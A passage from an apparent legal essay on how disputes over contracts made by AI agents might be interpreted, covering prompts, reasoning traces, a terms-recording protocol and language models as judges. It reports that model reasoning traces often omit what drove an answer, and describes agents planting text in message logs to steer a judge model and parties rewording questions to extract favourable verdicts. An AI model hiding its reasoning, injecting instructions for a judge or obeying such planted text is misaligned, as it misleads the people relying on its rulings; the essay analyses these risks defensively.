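A signed record stops a principal from changing its instructions later, but the principal can still write them to help its case in a dispute. The supplier could put "5% duplicates is reasonable in this trade" in every prompt, whether or not others in the trade agree. A prompt is therefore more convincing as evidence against the principal that wrote it than as evidence in its favour. Treating prompts this way would give principals a reason to write less down, although an agent with less detailed instructions would bargain less well for them.

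### Reasoning traces and reruns

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning trace looks like a record of what the agent meant. Hoffman, in *Cross-Examining Agentic Commercial Agents* (June 2026), separates two kinds of record that people tend to confuse. A provenance record lists an agent's prompt, authority, tool use and commitments, with times and signatures. Hoffman thinks builders of payment systems have nearly solved the problem of keeping these records. A fidelity record would show why the agent did what it did, and he doubts one exists for most current models.

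Hoffman's main evidence is a 2025 Anthropic study in which researchers planted hints in questions. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. That model is now old, and later ones may report their reasoning more faithfully, but Hoffman notes that incentives can also lead models to omit reasoning from the visible trace. Asking the agent afterwards is no better, because it composes a new explanation each time, and these may differ.

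In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), a Singapore court considered whether a mistake could undo trades that programs had made at about 250 times the market price. Because the programs followed fixed rules, the court could ask what the programmer had known when writing them. That question is harder to apply to a language model, because its developer never wrote a rule for a term like "deduplicated", and the principal who wrote the prompt may not have thought about the word.

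Even when a trace doesn't explain an agent's decision, it can show which readings the agent considered. Suppose the supplier's agent wrote before signing, "The buyer probably wants one row per person." The agent had thought of the buyer's reading, which matters if the question is whether the supplier's side had reason to know it. The trace does not prove that this thought influenced the agent's next message. The buyer may also have trouble obtaining the trace, since some providers keep the raw reasoning and give customers only a summary. And a principal that expects a court to read traces can instruct its agent to write that it takes "duplicate" to mean an identical row.

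Models differ in how they read messages, so an interpreter might want to know which model each agent used. A party could then run the same version on the same prompt and messages and ask it what the term means. *Generative Gap Filling* cites research in which accuracy varied by up to 15% across repeated runs of identical prompts, even under settings that should have removed the randomness. The result is worthless as evidence if a party can run the model a hundred times and submit only the ten most helpful answers. A neutral person could do the runs and report all of them, if the provider still offers that version. Even then, the results would show how the model usually reads the term, which may not be what the principal meant.

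### Past dealings without memory

American sales law lets a court interpret a contract in light of earlier transactions between the same parties, if these fairly establish a shared understanding. The parties here are the two principals, but the agent negotiating their sixth sale may start with no record of the first five. A firm's past conduct still counts when its new purchasing clerk knows nothing about it, so past dealings conducted through agents would probably count too. They are weak evidence of how the latest agent used a word, though, if that agent was never given a record of them.

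Past dealings are also easy to manufacture. Suppose a supplier sells a buyer 50 small files of 20 records, each file with one duplicate. Checking a file costs 5 credits and the duplicate costs the buyer 1, so the buyer's agent sensibly accepts every file unchecked. The supplier then sells the buyer a file of 10,000 records with 500 duplicates, and points to the 50 deliveries that the buyer accepted at the same 5% rate.

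Many agents will have no past dealings with each other when they make a deal. Hoffman discusses an approach that he traces to the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who compared judges to novelists taking turns on one book, each writing a chapter that fits the ones before. Under this approach, a court does not need to know what the agents thought, because it chooses the reading that best fits the structure of the deal, the parties' history and the customs of the trade. But Hoffman points out that two agents closing their first deal overnight have no shared history. He suggests that cases like the one about the two ships, which law teachers treat as an oddity, could become ordinary.

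### Whose intention matters

All of these records are supposed to help an interpreter find out what someone meant, but legal scholars disagree about whether an AI agent can mean anything. Much of the argument is about the objective theory of contract, under which the outward meaning of a person's words and conduct binds them, whatever they privately intended. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a Virginia farm owner wrote out an agreement to sell his farm after an evening of drinking and later claimed that he was joking. The court enforced the sale because the buyer had reason to take it seriously.

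In *Zombies, AI, and the "Objective" Theory of Contracts*, Toomey (2026) uses language models to argue that the objective theory can't be taken literally. Suppose one model offers a thousand widgets for 1,000 dollars and another accepts. An observer would see a contract, so a strict objective theory would have the state enforce it. Toomey finds this absurd, partly because it isn't clear that words mean anything if no one intended to communicate by them. Clouds that happen to spell out a sentence, for example, aren't telling anybody anything. He also argues that the usual reasons for enforcing contracts, such as respecting people's choices and protecting those who rely on promises, all depend on people's mental states. He concludes, following Lawrence Solan, that the objective theory is a rule of evidence. Courts look at outward signs because these are the best proof of what people agreed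 to, and because people lie about their private intentions.

Hoffman largely accepts this account of the theory but thinks the example is unlike the disputes courts will see. In most of those disputes, people will have deployed the agents and others will have relied on the result, as when a supplier ships goods. If firms could escape a deal by arguing that an agent had made it, they would deploy agents more carelessly. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected a similar argument from Air Canada, whose website chatbot had promised a customer a refund that the airline's policy did not allow.

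Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 states have adopted, electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual reviewed their actions or the terms. According to its official comment, the necessary intention comes from how people program and use the machine. Toomey regards this attribution as a fiction that needs its own justification. He would enforce an agreement between two people to be bound by whatever a model produces, because the people made that agreement. But a buyer whose agent deals with hundreds of unfamiliar suppliers has made no such agreement with them beforehand.

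Even if the statute establishes that the buyer is bound, it doesn't determine what the buyer is bound to. Agency law, the rules under which one person's acts bind another, has the same limit. McCormack and Hoffman imagine a manufacturer whose purchasing agent completes 12,000 transactions over a weekend and, because of a configuration error, accepts a clause that makes the manufacturer cover suppliers' losses from third-party claims. On Monday the manufacturer accepts the goods and pays the invoices. A court might find that the manufacturer ratified the contracts, meaning that it became bound by keeping the benefits, although the manufacturer would probably argue that it didn't know about the clause. If a supplier then claims for a loss that the clause may or may not cover, ratification doesn't determine whether the clause applies.

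Arbel and Hoffman point out at the end of *Generative Gap Filling* that the usual tools of interpretation, such as the parties' intent, their reasonable expectations and the bargain they would have struck, all presuppose a human principal with something in mind. Agency law offers no way to determine the meaning of a clause that the principal never read or considered. They suggest that "perhaps" the intention moves back to the principal's instructions, so that the prompt becomes the new parol evidence. They don't develop the idea, but say that someone will have to build the doctrine soon.

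The suggestion works best where the prompt covers the disputed point, as the catalogue instruction does. It helps less with a data-deletion clause that the agents invented themselves, since neither principal had a view about it. It must also be reconciled with the rule that one side's hidden wishes don't bind the other.

Daniel Gervais and John Nay take the opposite position in *The Phantom Agent* (2026), which Hoffman discusses. They argue that contract law has never depended on what anyone was thinking, so it doesn't matter if there is no mind behind the words. Hoffman thinks this is right about whether a contract exists, but less so about what it means. When the words support both readings, courts sometimes ask what the parties understood. If that fails, they use tie-breakers, such as requiring one side to prove its reading, as in the chicken case, or interpreting the clause against whoever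 drafted it. An interpreter can apply both tie-breakers to agents without knowing what any of them meant.

Some of this disagreement arises because "objective" has several meanings. Cohen finds four in *The Objective Theories of Contract and the Role of Fault*, and each would lead an interpreter to different records. If outward signs are evidence of real intentions, as Toomey believes, prompts are relevant. If what counts is what each party showed the other, the message log is relevant and the prompts mostly aren't. If what counts is what the parties wrote down, the final text is enough, and a party that failed to protect itself in writing bears the consequences. The fourth approach uses the average meaning and blames a party that later claims an unusual one. This suits agents fairly well, because an interpreter can ask how buyers of customer data generally use "duplicate" without deciding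 what a model can intend. But it only works if the term has a usual meaning in the trade, and in a new market it may not.

Parties can also choose what evidence may be used to interpret their agreement. Hoffman offers a draft merger clause for agents that makes the signed order conclusive evidence of the terms and bars both sides from using prompts, logs or reasoning traces to interpret it. That material remains admissible for other purposes, including proving fraud and resolving disputes about whether an agent exceeded its authority.

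The exception for authority could let much of the excluded evidence back in. A buyer whose prompt set a limit of 50 duplicates can't use that prompt to show what "reasonable" means. But the buyer could argue that its agent had no authority to accept more than 50, and offer the same sentence as proof. A judge who has read the prompt to decide the question of authority may find it hard to ignore when interpreting "reasonable".

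### The Legal Context Protocol

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) and Integra Ledger, a blockchain company that works with the legal industry, launched the Legal Context Protocol (LCP) on 24 June 2026. Founding contributors include Google, IBM and the payments company Circle. The LCP is an open standard for recording which terms governed a purchase. Payment systems already record what an agent paid and identity systems record which agent acted, but neither supplies the legal terms, according to the AAA's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol*.

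Under the Legal Context Protocol's draft specification, a seller puts a small file at a standard address on its website. The file links to a document containing the terms and can include the document's hash, a fingerprint of its contents. The buyer's agent downloads the document and calculates its hash. If the two hashes match, the agent keeps a copy and pays, and the payment record includes the hash. In a later dispute, either side can recalculate the hash from its own copy and compare it with the one in the payment record, so neither has to trust the other's files. The draft has four levels of assurance, and the lowest has a link to the terms but no hash.

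The standard doesn't set any terms or make an agreement enforceable. The payments news outlet PYMNTS reported in *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) that the standard also halts expensive or unfamiliar purchases until a person approves them. The AAA describes it as an audit trail that doesn't block or slow a deal. The two accounts may be compatible if the buyer's software does the halting, since in one of the draft's worked examples the buyer's policy blocks payment until the hash matches.

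Like the hash in a Ricardian contract, this hash proves which words the agents accepted but not what those words mean. McCormack expects the protocol to end disputes about which terms the parties accepted, but not disputes about performance or authority.

That would still settle which of several records is the agreement, provided that the agents write their negotiated changes into the document before they pay. The protocol may also prevent some ambiguity, because an agent can find the seller's definition of "duplicate" before it commits. This will only help if the seller has written a definition and the agent checks it against what its principal wants.

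Prompts could be better evidence if each principal recorded a hash of its prompt at signing, kept the prompt secret, and revealed it only if a dispute arose. The other side could then check that the prompt had not changed, but not whether the principal had written it sincerely.

### The cost of reading context again

In the example based on Posner's formula, reading only the text was slightly cheaper with human lawyers because considering context added 100 credits to the cost of each dispute. Suppose a judge model lowers the process cost to 10 credits for the text alone and 20 for text and context. Drafting still costs 20, the chance of a dispute is still 10%, and a mistaken ruling still costs 450. In the last column, the parties have manufactured so much of the context that the interpreter makes more mistakes with it than without it.

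| | Text only | Text and honest context | Text and manufactured context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Process, if there is a dispute | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Chance of a mistaken ruling | 30% | 10% | 35% |
| Expected cost of mistakes | 135 | 45 | 157.5 |
| Total cost of a dispute | 145 | 65 | 177.5 |
| Total cost of the contract | 34.5 | 26.5 | 37.75 |

Using honest context now gives much better results than reading the text alone, but using manufactured context gives worse results. Context is worth reading as long as it keeps the mistake rate below about 28%. The three totals rank in the same order if a mistake costs only the 150 credits that the two agents lose together.

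The cost of reading context now hardly affects the result. Considering context adds 10 credits to the cost of a dispute, or 1 credit per contract, while honest context saves 9 credits per contract by preventing mistakes. Between agents, Schwartz and Scott's case for relying on the text would therefore have to rest mainly on the risk that a party makes up a meaning to escape a bad deal.

If the 35% rate applied only to disputes in which someone had manufactured evidence, and the 10% rate to the rest, using context would still be cheaper than text alone until about 71% of disputes involved manufactured evidence. But that share would not stay fixed, because an interpreter who reads everything gives agents a reason to plant evidence. Planting also adds costs to contracts that never lead to a dispute, because each agent has to write self-serving statements and watch for the other's. If this cost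 the two sides more than 8 credits per contract, text alone would be cheaper even if the interpreter were never fooled.

An interpreter could also read only the records that are hardest to fake. Suppose it read the final text and a message log signed by both sides, but no prompts, traces or reruns. If this cost 15 credits per dispute and led to mistakes in 15% of disputes, the contract would cost 28.25 credits in total. That is 1.75 more than if the interpreter read every record and nobody cheated, and 6.25 less than if it read only the text.

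## Language models as interpreters

The customer-records calculations used invented mistake rates. If a judge model misreads one contract in ten, a ruling is well worth a few credits, but if it misreads one in three, the parties may do better to spend more on drafting. Researchers have begun to measure how often models read contracts correctly, with results ranging from nearly perfect to no better than a coin toss, partly because the studies tested very different tasks.

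### What a judge model receives and returns

A judge model receives the contract, a description of what happened and a question. It may also receive a record of the negotiation, other evidence and instructions on how to decide. In the customer-records dispute, the question might be whether a file with 180 duplicates meets the promise of data "deduplicated to a reasonable standard". The model may answer yes or no, pick a reading from a list, write a missing clause, or give a ruling with reasons.

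It can also help to know how close the model was to answering the other way. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each candidate for the next token, so a researcher can look up the probability of "yes" at the start of the answer. The researcher can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number, or run it many times and count the answers.

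Anyone who uses a language model to interpret a contract has to choose the model, the evidence, the wording of the question and the method of scoring the answer. These choices mattered little in CT-Bench, where the judge model only had to find a square in a conversation. They matter more when the contract could reasonably mean two things.

### Hiding a clause and asking readers to recover it

Rulings are hard to grade because there is seldom an agreed answer to compare them with. A court's decision may itself be wrong, and parties in a dispute have reason to misremember what they meant. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman avoid this problem by hiding a clause that the parties had negotiated and signed, asking readers to predict it from the rest of the contract, and using the signed clause as the correct answer.

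They took three contracts from American court files and wrote a dispute for each that the hidden clause would have decided. In one, a talent agency booked a rapper who cancelled after a fall. Readers chose from four answers on whether the agency still earned its commission. The hidden clause gave it the commission unless its own gross negligence had caused the cancellation. In another, an injured worker hired a law firm for a share of any payout, then accepted 60,000 dollars from his employer without telling the firm. The third was the bottle contract.

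The readers were 465 members of the public, 77 law students, 48 lawyers and judges, and six language models, each run 20 times. The models also took two altered versions of the test, one that gave them only the contract's title and one that gave them a contract rewritten to favour the opposite side.

| Reader | What the reader saw | Correct on the main question |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | | 25% |
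| Members of the public | Full contract | 55% |
| Lawyers | Full contract | 59% |
| Models | Full contract | 88% |
| Models | Title only | 68% |
| Models | Contract rewritten to favour the other side | 60% |

The models ranged from 70% for GLM 5.1 to 100% for Claude Opus 4.6. The lawyers' small lead over the public was not statistically significant. A follow-up question tested whether readers also knew the hidden clause's details, such as the exception for gross negligence. About 26% of people and 54% of model runs answered both questions correctly, compared with about 6% by chance. No model answered the follow-up on the bottles correctly, which lowered the models' average.

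In the fourth and fifth rows, the models beat chance by 63 percentage points with the full contract and by 43 with only the title. This fits Arbel and Hoffman's estimate that about two-thirds of the success came from general expectations about such deals and one-third from the particular contract's language. Without the text, accuracy fell almost to chance on the rapper's contract, because the deal was unusual for its kind, but did not fall at all on the other two.

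Those expectations lowered the models' accuracy by 28 points on the rewritten contracts, because the models changed their predictions too little when the text favoured the other side. A judge model can therefore rule partly on what contracts of that type usually provide, even when it is given the contract.

Arbel and Hoffman also checked whether the models were simply good at multiple-choice tests. They hid a clause in each of 145 recent agreements from the SEC's public database and asked models who should win a dispute. In many disputes, a model could name the winner without seeing the contract. Among the disputes that other models mostly got wrong without the contract, adding it raised accuracy from 26% to 49%, which is no better than chance on a yes-or-no question.

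### Usual terms and unusual ones

Another test again used multiple-choice questions, based on 119 commercial contracts, nearly all filed in 2025 or 2026, with one clause hidden in each. Six models chose the right answer 87% of the time, and each scored between 84% and 92%. Two of the models, whose training had ended by August 2025, were no less accurate on contracts filed after that date, so they were not just recalling documents they had seen.

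Accuracy depended on how standard the terms were.

| Type of agreement or term | Models correct |
|---|---|
| Promissory notes (written promises to repay a loan) | 98% |
| Securities and subscription agreements | 96% |
| Credit facilities | 95% |
| Employment agreements | 76% |
| Registration rights (an investor's right to have its shares made publicly tradable) | 67% |
| Indemnification (one side's promise to cover the other's losses) | 61% |

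Another model sorted the hidden clauses by whether they followed the usual market or legal rule. The six models recovered 93.6% of those that did and 59.8% of those that didn't. The five contracts that all six missed each reversed a usual rule. For example, one let a licensee pass its rights on to anyone without asking the licensor. The sorting was exploratory and experts might have classified some clauses differently, but the rate for the rewritten contracts was also about 60%.

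Arbel and Hoffman point out that 60% still beat every group of people they tested. However, the people saw only the three original contracts, not the rewritten ones or the 119 new ones, so the experiment doesn't show whether lawyers would do better or worse than models on unusual terms.

Buyers and sellers can use these two rates to estimate how accurate a judge model would be on their own contracts. If a fifth of the disputed terms are unusual, the model is correct about 87% of the time. If half are unusual, it is correct about 77% of the time, and if four-fifths are, about 67%. Unusual terms are probably more common in real disputes than in signed clauses, because parties tend to settle when the answer is easy to predict.

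The errors also fall unevenly on the two sides. Schwartz and Scott's argument for text depends on an interpreter whose mistakes balance out over many contracts. A judge model that leans towards the usual term will mostly err against whichever party bargained for something else. In the catalogue example, the buyer wanted one record per household. If most sales of customer data count one record per person, a judge model reading an unclear contract would probably rule against this buyer every time, so its errors would not balance out even over hundreds of purchases.

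One-off deals are therefore the worst case for the method. Arbel and Hoffman give examples of newcomers whose contracts used words with a local meaning, including a carpet subcontractor new to Hawaii and an Orthodox cantor who disagreed with a Miami Beach hotel over whether his Passover engagement covered a second ceremonial meal. They think a model would be inappropriate for interpreting such contracts unless the parties chose it in advance. Many deals between agents will be one-off in this sense because the agents share no trade or history.

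There are two further reasons for caution about agents. First, the hidden clauses had been part of the contract, so the remaining text may have contained traces of them. The rapper's contract, for instance, stated elsewhere that a cancellation did not affect the agency's right to commission. A term that nobody ever wrote leaves fewer traces. Second, Arbel and Hoffman argue that clauses predict one another because people bargained over them together, for example by trading a lower price for a stricter warranty. They doubt that contracts assembled by agents will carry the same information about anyone's intentions.

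Researchers could test this directly by having agents with different principals negotiate sales agreements that define "duplicate", then hiding the definition and checking whether a judge model recovers it from the rest of the agreement.

### The case against models as interpreters

Judge Kevin Newsom consulted ChatGPT about the word "landscaping" because he thought that models trained on enormous amounts of ordinary writing should reflect how people use words. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on 138 invented insurance disputes. Each included a policy definition, a description of a loss, and a question about whether the policy covered it. An earlier study had put the same disputes to more than 1,300 American English speakers, about 30 for each dispute.

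The researchers asked 15 models each question in nine ways. For example, they reversed "yes or no" to "no or yes", asked whether the customer was not covered, or asked whether the model agreed that the customer was covered. With the plainest wording, six models gave the same answer to more than 90% of the disputes, whatever the facts. Only nine of the 2,070 model-dispute pairs produced the same verdict under all nine wordings.

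That last figure makes the models look worse than they were. One of the wordings asked whether the model disagreed that the customer was not covered, which confuses people too. GPT-4, the strongest model in the test, gave the same verdict under at least seven of the nine wordings in 125 of the 138 disputes. But even without the four most troublesome wordings, the verdicts were unanimous in only a third of cases across all the models.

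GPT-4 was also the model closest to human opinion. With the plainest wording, its probabilities accounted for 60% of the variation in how many people thought the policy applied. A rule based on those probabilities predicted the majority's view 83% of the time, compared with 61% for always answering "covered". GPT-4 was badly wrong about one dispute, in which a policy covered a sudden flow of water from inside the house and the customer's bathtub cracked and leaked paint. It strongly favoured coverage, but only 17% of people thought the policy applied.

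These were mostly small open models, and the researchers deliberately chose ones with little training beyond learning to predict text and follow instructions. This suits a test of whether training on a lot of text is enough, but the results are a poor guide to the models available in late 2026. The researchers also scored each model by its first token, without letting it reason.

Other critics found the same weakness using different study designs. In *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation? Don't Take Their Word for It*, Brandon Waldon and colleagues used two scenarios to show that small edits to a question can easily change a model's judgment. Jonathan Choi's *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* used five contract disputes from an earlier paper by Arbel and Hoffman. Choi generated 2,000 rewordings of each question and found that answers depended heavily on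 the wording, the choice of model and the method of converting its output into a verdict.

Newer models still have this problem. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 judge models from six providers on 880 items, asking for each judgment in two wordings that meant the same thing. The items were not contracts, but the study separated the effect of rewording from a model's ordinary inconsistency by also measuring how often each model agreed with itself on an identical prompt. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, by enough to matter in practice on two of them. The least stable task was grading on a scale, which is a bad sign for words like "reasonable" that require judging how good something is. *When Wording Steers the Evaluation* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that framing a question positively or negatively swayed 14 judge models, in ways that differed between model families.

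Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, distinguish a reliability gap, meaning that small changes to the model, settings or prompt can change the result, from an epistemic gap, meaning that even a perfectly stable method might measure the wrong thing. Asking thousands of cereal eaters how hot the sun is would give a stable average, but it wouldn't measure the sun's temperature. They argue that no experiment can show a model's interpretations to be correct, because nobody has access to a text's true legal meaning to check them against.

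The masking experiment partly answers this. If the aim is to find out what the parties agreed, the signed clause is the correct answer, and the models found it more often than people did. This reasoning seems right for gaps where the parties agreed on a term but didn't write it down. It doesn't extend to disputes over a word already in the contract. If one agent used "duplicate" to mean identical rows and the other used it to mean rows from the same household, no hidden clause would show who was right.

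### Whether people vary as much

Arbel and Hoffman also reply that the critics compare models with an ideal interpreter instead of a person. Part of Choi's study asked people and models to rate how well a word fits something, such as whether "sandwich" fits a taco. Arbel and Hoffman calculated from Choi's data that individual models were about as close to the average human answer as the typical person was. The typical person was 21 to 23 percentage points away from that average, and GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were 20 to 24 points away.

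They also recalculated how often rewording changed GPT-4.1's verdict in Choi's five contract disputes. The verdict changed in at most 3% of rewordings in two disputes, 2% to 9% in a third, and between 28% and 52% in the other two. All five were hard cases that had reached appeal courts, so verdicts on them should be less stable than verdicts on everyday disputes.

Human judges are inconsistent. In *Judge AI*, Eric Posner and Shivam Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that researchers had earlier given to 31 American federal judges. The experiment varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy for the defendant did not. The judges responded to sympathy rather than precedent, and their rate of upholding the decision changed by 45 percentage points depending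 on the defendant. Posner and Saran called GPT-4o a formalist, and none of the prompts they tried made it behave more like the judges.

A formalist judge has advantages for commercial contracts. Neither agent in the customer-records sale deserves sympathy, and both sides can plan more easily when the judge sticks to the rules. But the evidence comes from GPT-4o, an old model, and from a war crimes appeal, which is very different from a sale of data. Interpreting "reasonable" also requires judgment about the circumstances as well as rules.

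The comparison with people answers the objection that models are unusually erratic readers, but it is less convincing as a defence of using them to decide disputes, for three reasons. First, in their own test, Arbel and Hoffman asked each question about the 145 agreements twice, once about whether one side should win and once about the other, and the two answers were consistent only about 85% of the time.

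Second, people's errors are easier to average out. If 30 people each miss the average answer in their own way, a poll of all 30 will be much closer to it. The six models in the test of 119 contracts tended to fail on the same ones, with an average correlation of 0.54 between their errors (0 means the errors are unrelated, and 1 means they always coincide). Asking more models therefore helps less than asking more people.

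Third, a party can privately ask a model the same question in a hundred different wordings and then choose one that worked, which it can't do with a human judge. The table shows the chance of finding at least one wording that works, assuming each rewording has a fixed, independent chance of producing the verdict the party wants.

| Share of wordings that give the desired verdict | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
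|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 18% | 87% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | Over 99% |
| 40% | 40% | 99% | Over 99% |

A verdict that holds in 98% of wordings is very stable if a neutral person writes the question. But a party who wants the other verdict could probably get it from the same model within 100 attempts at rewording the question. This estimate assumes that the rewordings are independent. Real ones are not, so the true probability would be lower, but agents can try far more than 100. A small average flip rate is therefore a good reply to the critics only if neither party controls the question.

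### One answer where two are legitimate

A judge model, like a court, has to choose a reading to decide a case. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* describes what goes wrong when a model chooses one reading of an ambiguous term and bypasses the process by which people would normally argue about its meaning. Human institutions often settle unclear words too, but their decisions usually have an identifiable author, reasons that others can examine, and a way to object. A model produces a confident answer in seconds, and readers tend to treat it as final.

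The paper is a conceptual argument and doesn't measure how often this happens. Two of the risks it describes apply directly to contracts. A reader may never learn about the alternatives, including borderline cases that the model has forced into a clear category. The model may also replace the user's criteria with its own and present the result as neutral. A judge model that treats 180 duplicates as unreasonable has applied some view of how much work a supplier owes for 1,000 credits, whether or not it states that view in its ruling.

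Losing alternative readings can change who wins. Textualist courts hear outside evidence only if the words are ambiguous, so an interpreter that doesn't notice the ambiguity never reaches the evidence. In *Beyond Words*, Jonathan Scher (2026) tested whether GPT-4 Turbo could decide if a text is ambiguous. It disagreed with a federal appeals court in four of eight cases. Eight cases are too few for a reliable rate and the model is old, but the task is central to textualism.

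It would help to use two prompts, one asking for every reading that a reasonable party might have had in mind and a later one asking which reading the evidence supports. If the evidence doesn't settle the question, the judge model could apply a tie-breaker, as Judge Friendly did when he required the buyer to prove the narrower meaning of "chicken". The model's stated confidence is a weaker safeguard. Arbel and Hoffman calculate that in one of Choi's disputes, the model's token probabilities implied that at least 28% of rewordings changed the verdict, while its stated confidence implied at most 3.5%.

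Vague terms can also encourage caution, an effect that a fast judge model might remove. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* cites evidence that drivers slow down and look around more when a street has fewer markings, because they have to work out for themselves what is safe. A supplier that doesn't know where "reasonable" ends has a similar reason to leave a margin. If it can ask the judge model at any time whether 240 duplicates would pass, it can deliver the worst file that would pass. The vague standard then works like the fixed limit of 200, except that the number isn't written in the agreement.

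### When the judge and one party share a model

In a dispute between agents, the judge may run on the same model as one of the parties. Suppose the supplier's agent and the judge run on one model and the buyer's agent runs on another. The supplier's agent may have taken "duplicate" to mean an identical row partly because its model tends to read the word that way. The judge probably has the same tendency, so it may find the supplier's reading the natural one without favouring the supplier.

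The evidence for this is indirect. In the test of 119 contracts, even six models from different developers shared many errors, with correlations between pairs ranging from 0.36 to 0.75. Two copies of one model would presumably agree more than that, at least when given the same instructions. By the same reasoning, a judge from a third developer would be more independent, but not fully, since it may share the expectations that misled the others.

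Detecting whether a judge favours a party takes a different check from detecting whether it shares that party's reading. Giving the judge the same record with the parties' names exchanged can reveal favouritism. If the same name wins both times, the judge is biased. If the same argument wins both times, the judge may still share the supplier's reading, which this test cannot detect. Running judges from several developers might reveal a shared reading if they disagree. A judge could also prefer submissions written in its own style, and having other software put both sides' arguments into one plain format might reduce that effect.

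Sharing a model with the judge can help a party even if the judge is fair. The supplier's agent can predict the ruling by querying its own model, then decide whether to deliver a better file or contest the claim. The buyer can do the same if it knows which model the judge uses and can afford to run it. If the judge's model is undisclosed and happens to match one side's, that side has an advantage that the other may never discover.

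### Writing for the judge

An agent that knows which model will decide a dispute can tailor its writing to that model. During the dispute, it can test many versions of its argument. Much earlier, it can propose contract wording that the model reads in its favour but that may look neutral to the other agent and to any person who checks it. Waldon and colleagues warn that users can get models to reflect the views those users already hold. A party to a dispute has a stronger motive to do this than a curious judge.

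An agent may plant text in the message log to influence the model judging a dispute. A human judge knows that a party's letter is evidence and not a direction from the court, but a model may treat such text as an instruction. Whoever sets up the model therefore has to mark clearly which text comes from the parties and instruct the model never to follow requests in it. This reduces the risk but does not remove it.

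The most useful protection is to have a neutral person or program question the model. If the questioner asks the same question in several fixed wordings and counts the answers, a party gains nothing from searching for a favourable wording. The parties still choose their arguments, so the judge model should receive both sides' arguments together. Arbel and Hoffman suggest similar rules for courts. A party that offers a model's prediction as evidence must disclose the model, version, prompt, settings and tools, so that the other side can run its own query, and courts should punish manipulation severely. They want the prediction to be one piece of evidence for a human judge, who still gives reasons. However, they think arbitration by AI may be justified for small disputes if the parties have agreed to it.

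### Changes of version

A provider may replace a model between the signing of an agreement and a dispute over its terms. During a two-year agreement to supply data every month, the model meant to interpret the agreement could be replaced several times, and a newer version may interpret "duplicate" differently. This is a problem even if the newer model is better, because a party may have priced the deal on the older model's interpretation.

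A model's answers can also depend on how it is run. In one comparison in *JudgeSense*, a judge model agreed with its own earlier answers much less often inside an agent harness than when researchers called it directly. To reproduce a ruling, the parties would therefore have to record the harness, settings and prompt as well as the model's name and version.

The single sale of 10,000 records is safer because a dispute would probably arise within days. Long contracts are exposed to version changes, and they also need an interpreter most because unforeseen events are most likely during them.

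### Choice of Model clauses

Arbel and Hoffman propose that parties settle these questions when they sign. Contracts already specify which country's law governs and which court will hear a dispute. A Choice of Model clause would likewise specify which model interprets unclear or missing terms, and with what prompt and software. Some contracts already let an outside text control meaning. Derivatives contracts adopt an industry body's definitions, and some agreements name a dictionary for undefined words.

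Such a clause prevents the parties from searching for a favourable model after a dispute begins. It also lets both sides test the draft before they commit. The two agents in the customer-records sale could ask the named model whether 180 duplicates would be reasonable, and whether two people at one address count as one customer. If the buyer's agent disliked an answer, it could propose a definition. Agents could test hundreds of invented situations for almost nothing, which would partly make up for their habit of not raising unclear terms.

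Arbel and Hoffman expect fewer accidental gaps as a result, but the remaining gaps become harder to interpret. If both parties saw the model's prediction and said nothing, they may have accepted it, or one may have disliked it but kept quiet for fear of losing the deal. An agent's testing logs might show which happened, if an interpreter is allowed to read them. If only one agent ran the tests, the other's silence shows little about what its principal wanted.

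The clause must be detailed to work. Arbel and Hoffman think that a clause naming a model without a version should cover its successors, as a reference to an industry standard usually covers later editions. Parties who want the original version must specify it, and they depend on the provider to keep it available. A careful clause for the customer-records sale would state the version and a replacement, the evidence the judge may read, the exact questions, the number of runs, and how many answers must agree.

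Naming several models gives less protection against one model's quirks than it seems to, because the errors of current models are strongly correlated. Even a unanimous panel can be wrong about an unusual term. On two of the 119 contracts, all six models chose the same wrong answer. A panel that needed a strict majority also failed to reach a verdict on eight of the 119. Arbel and Hoffman recommend treating disagreement between models as a sign that the dispute needs closer examination.

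Courts may refuse to apply a Choice of Model clause because it selects a method of interpretation rather than a definition or a set of laws. The clause can also be unclear. For example, if the named model runs with a new harness, the parties may disagree about whether it is still the model they chose. David Charny, a contracts scholar, observed that no text can completely specify how to interpret itself, since the instructions also need interpreting.

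Even a perfectly drafted clause leaves some problems with judge models unsolved. If the model is fixed in advance, each side knows which model will interpret the contract, so a party with more computing power can search harder for wording that favours it. A large platform could also require every seller to accept the platform's own model, even in disputes where the platform has an interest. The clause makes rulings more predictable but not more accurate, so the buyer who wants one record per household still has to say so in the contract.

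## Who has the last word

A Choice of Model clause specifies which model interprets a term, but the losing side can still claim the model got it wrong, and the winning side still needs to be paid. To end a dispute, the agents' principals need a ruling that neither can reopen and some way to make the loser comply. Courts, arbitrators, panels of models and votes by token holders all offer both, at very different prices. To compare them, suppose one credit is worth one US dollar. The customer-records sale then costs 1,000 dollars, and a wrong ruling costs up to 450 dollars.

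### Courts and human arbitrators

In court, the buyer files a complaint and the supplier answers it. The two sides exchange documents, the judge decides from the text or holds a trial, and the loser can appeal. Courts have the strongest powers of any of these bodies. A judge can order the supplier to hand over its agent's prompt, and officials can seize money from its bank account. The judge has no stake in the result. But a full lawsuit takes months or years, and the lawyers would cost far more than 450 dollars. A small-claims court is cheaper, but it may be little use against a supplier in another country, or one the buyer knows only as an agent's address.

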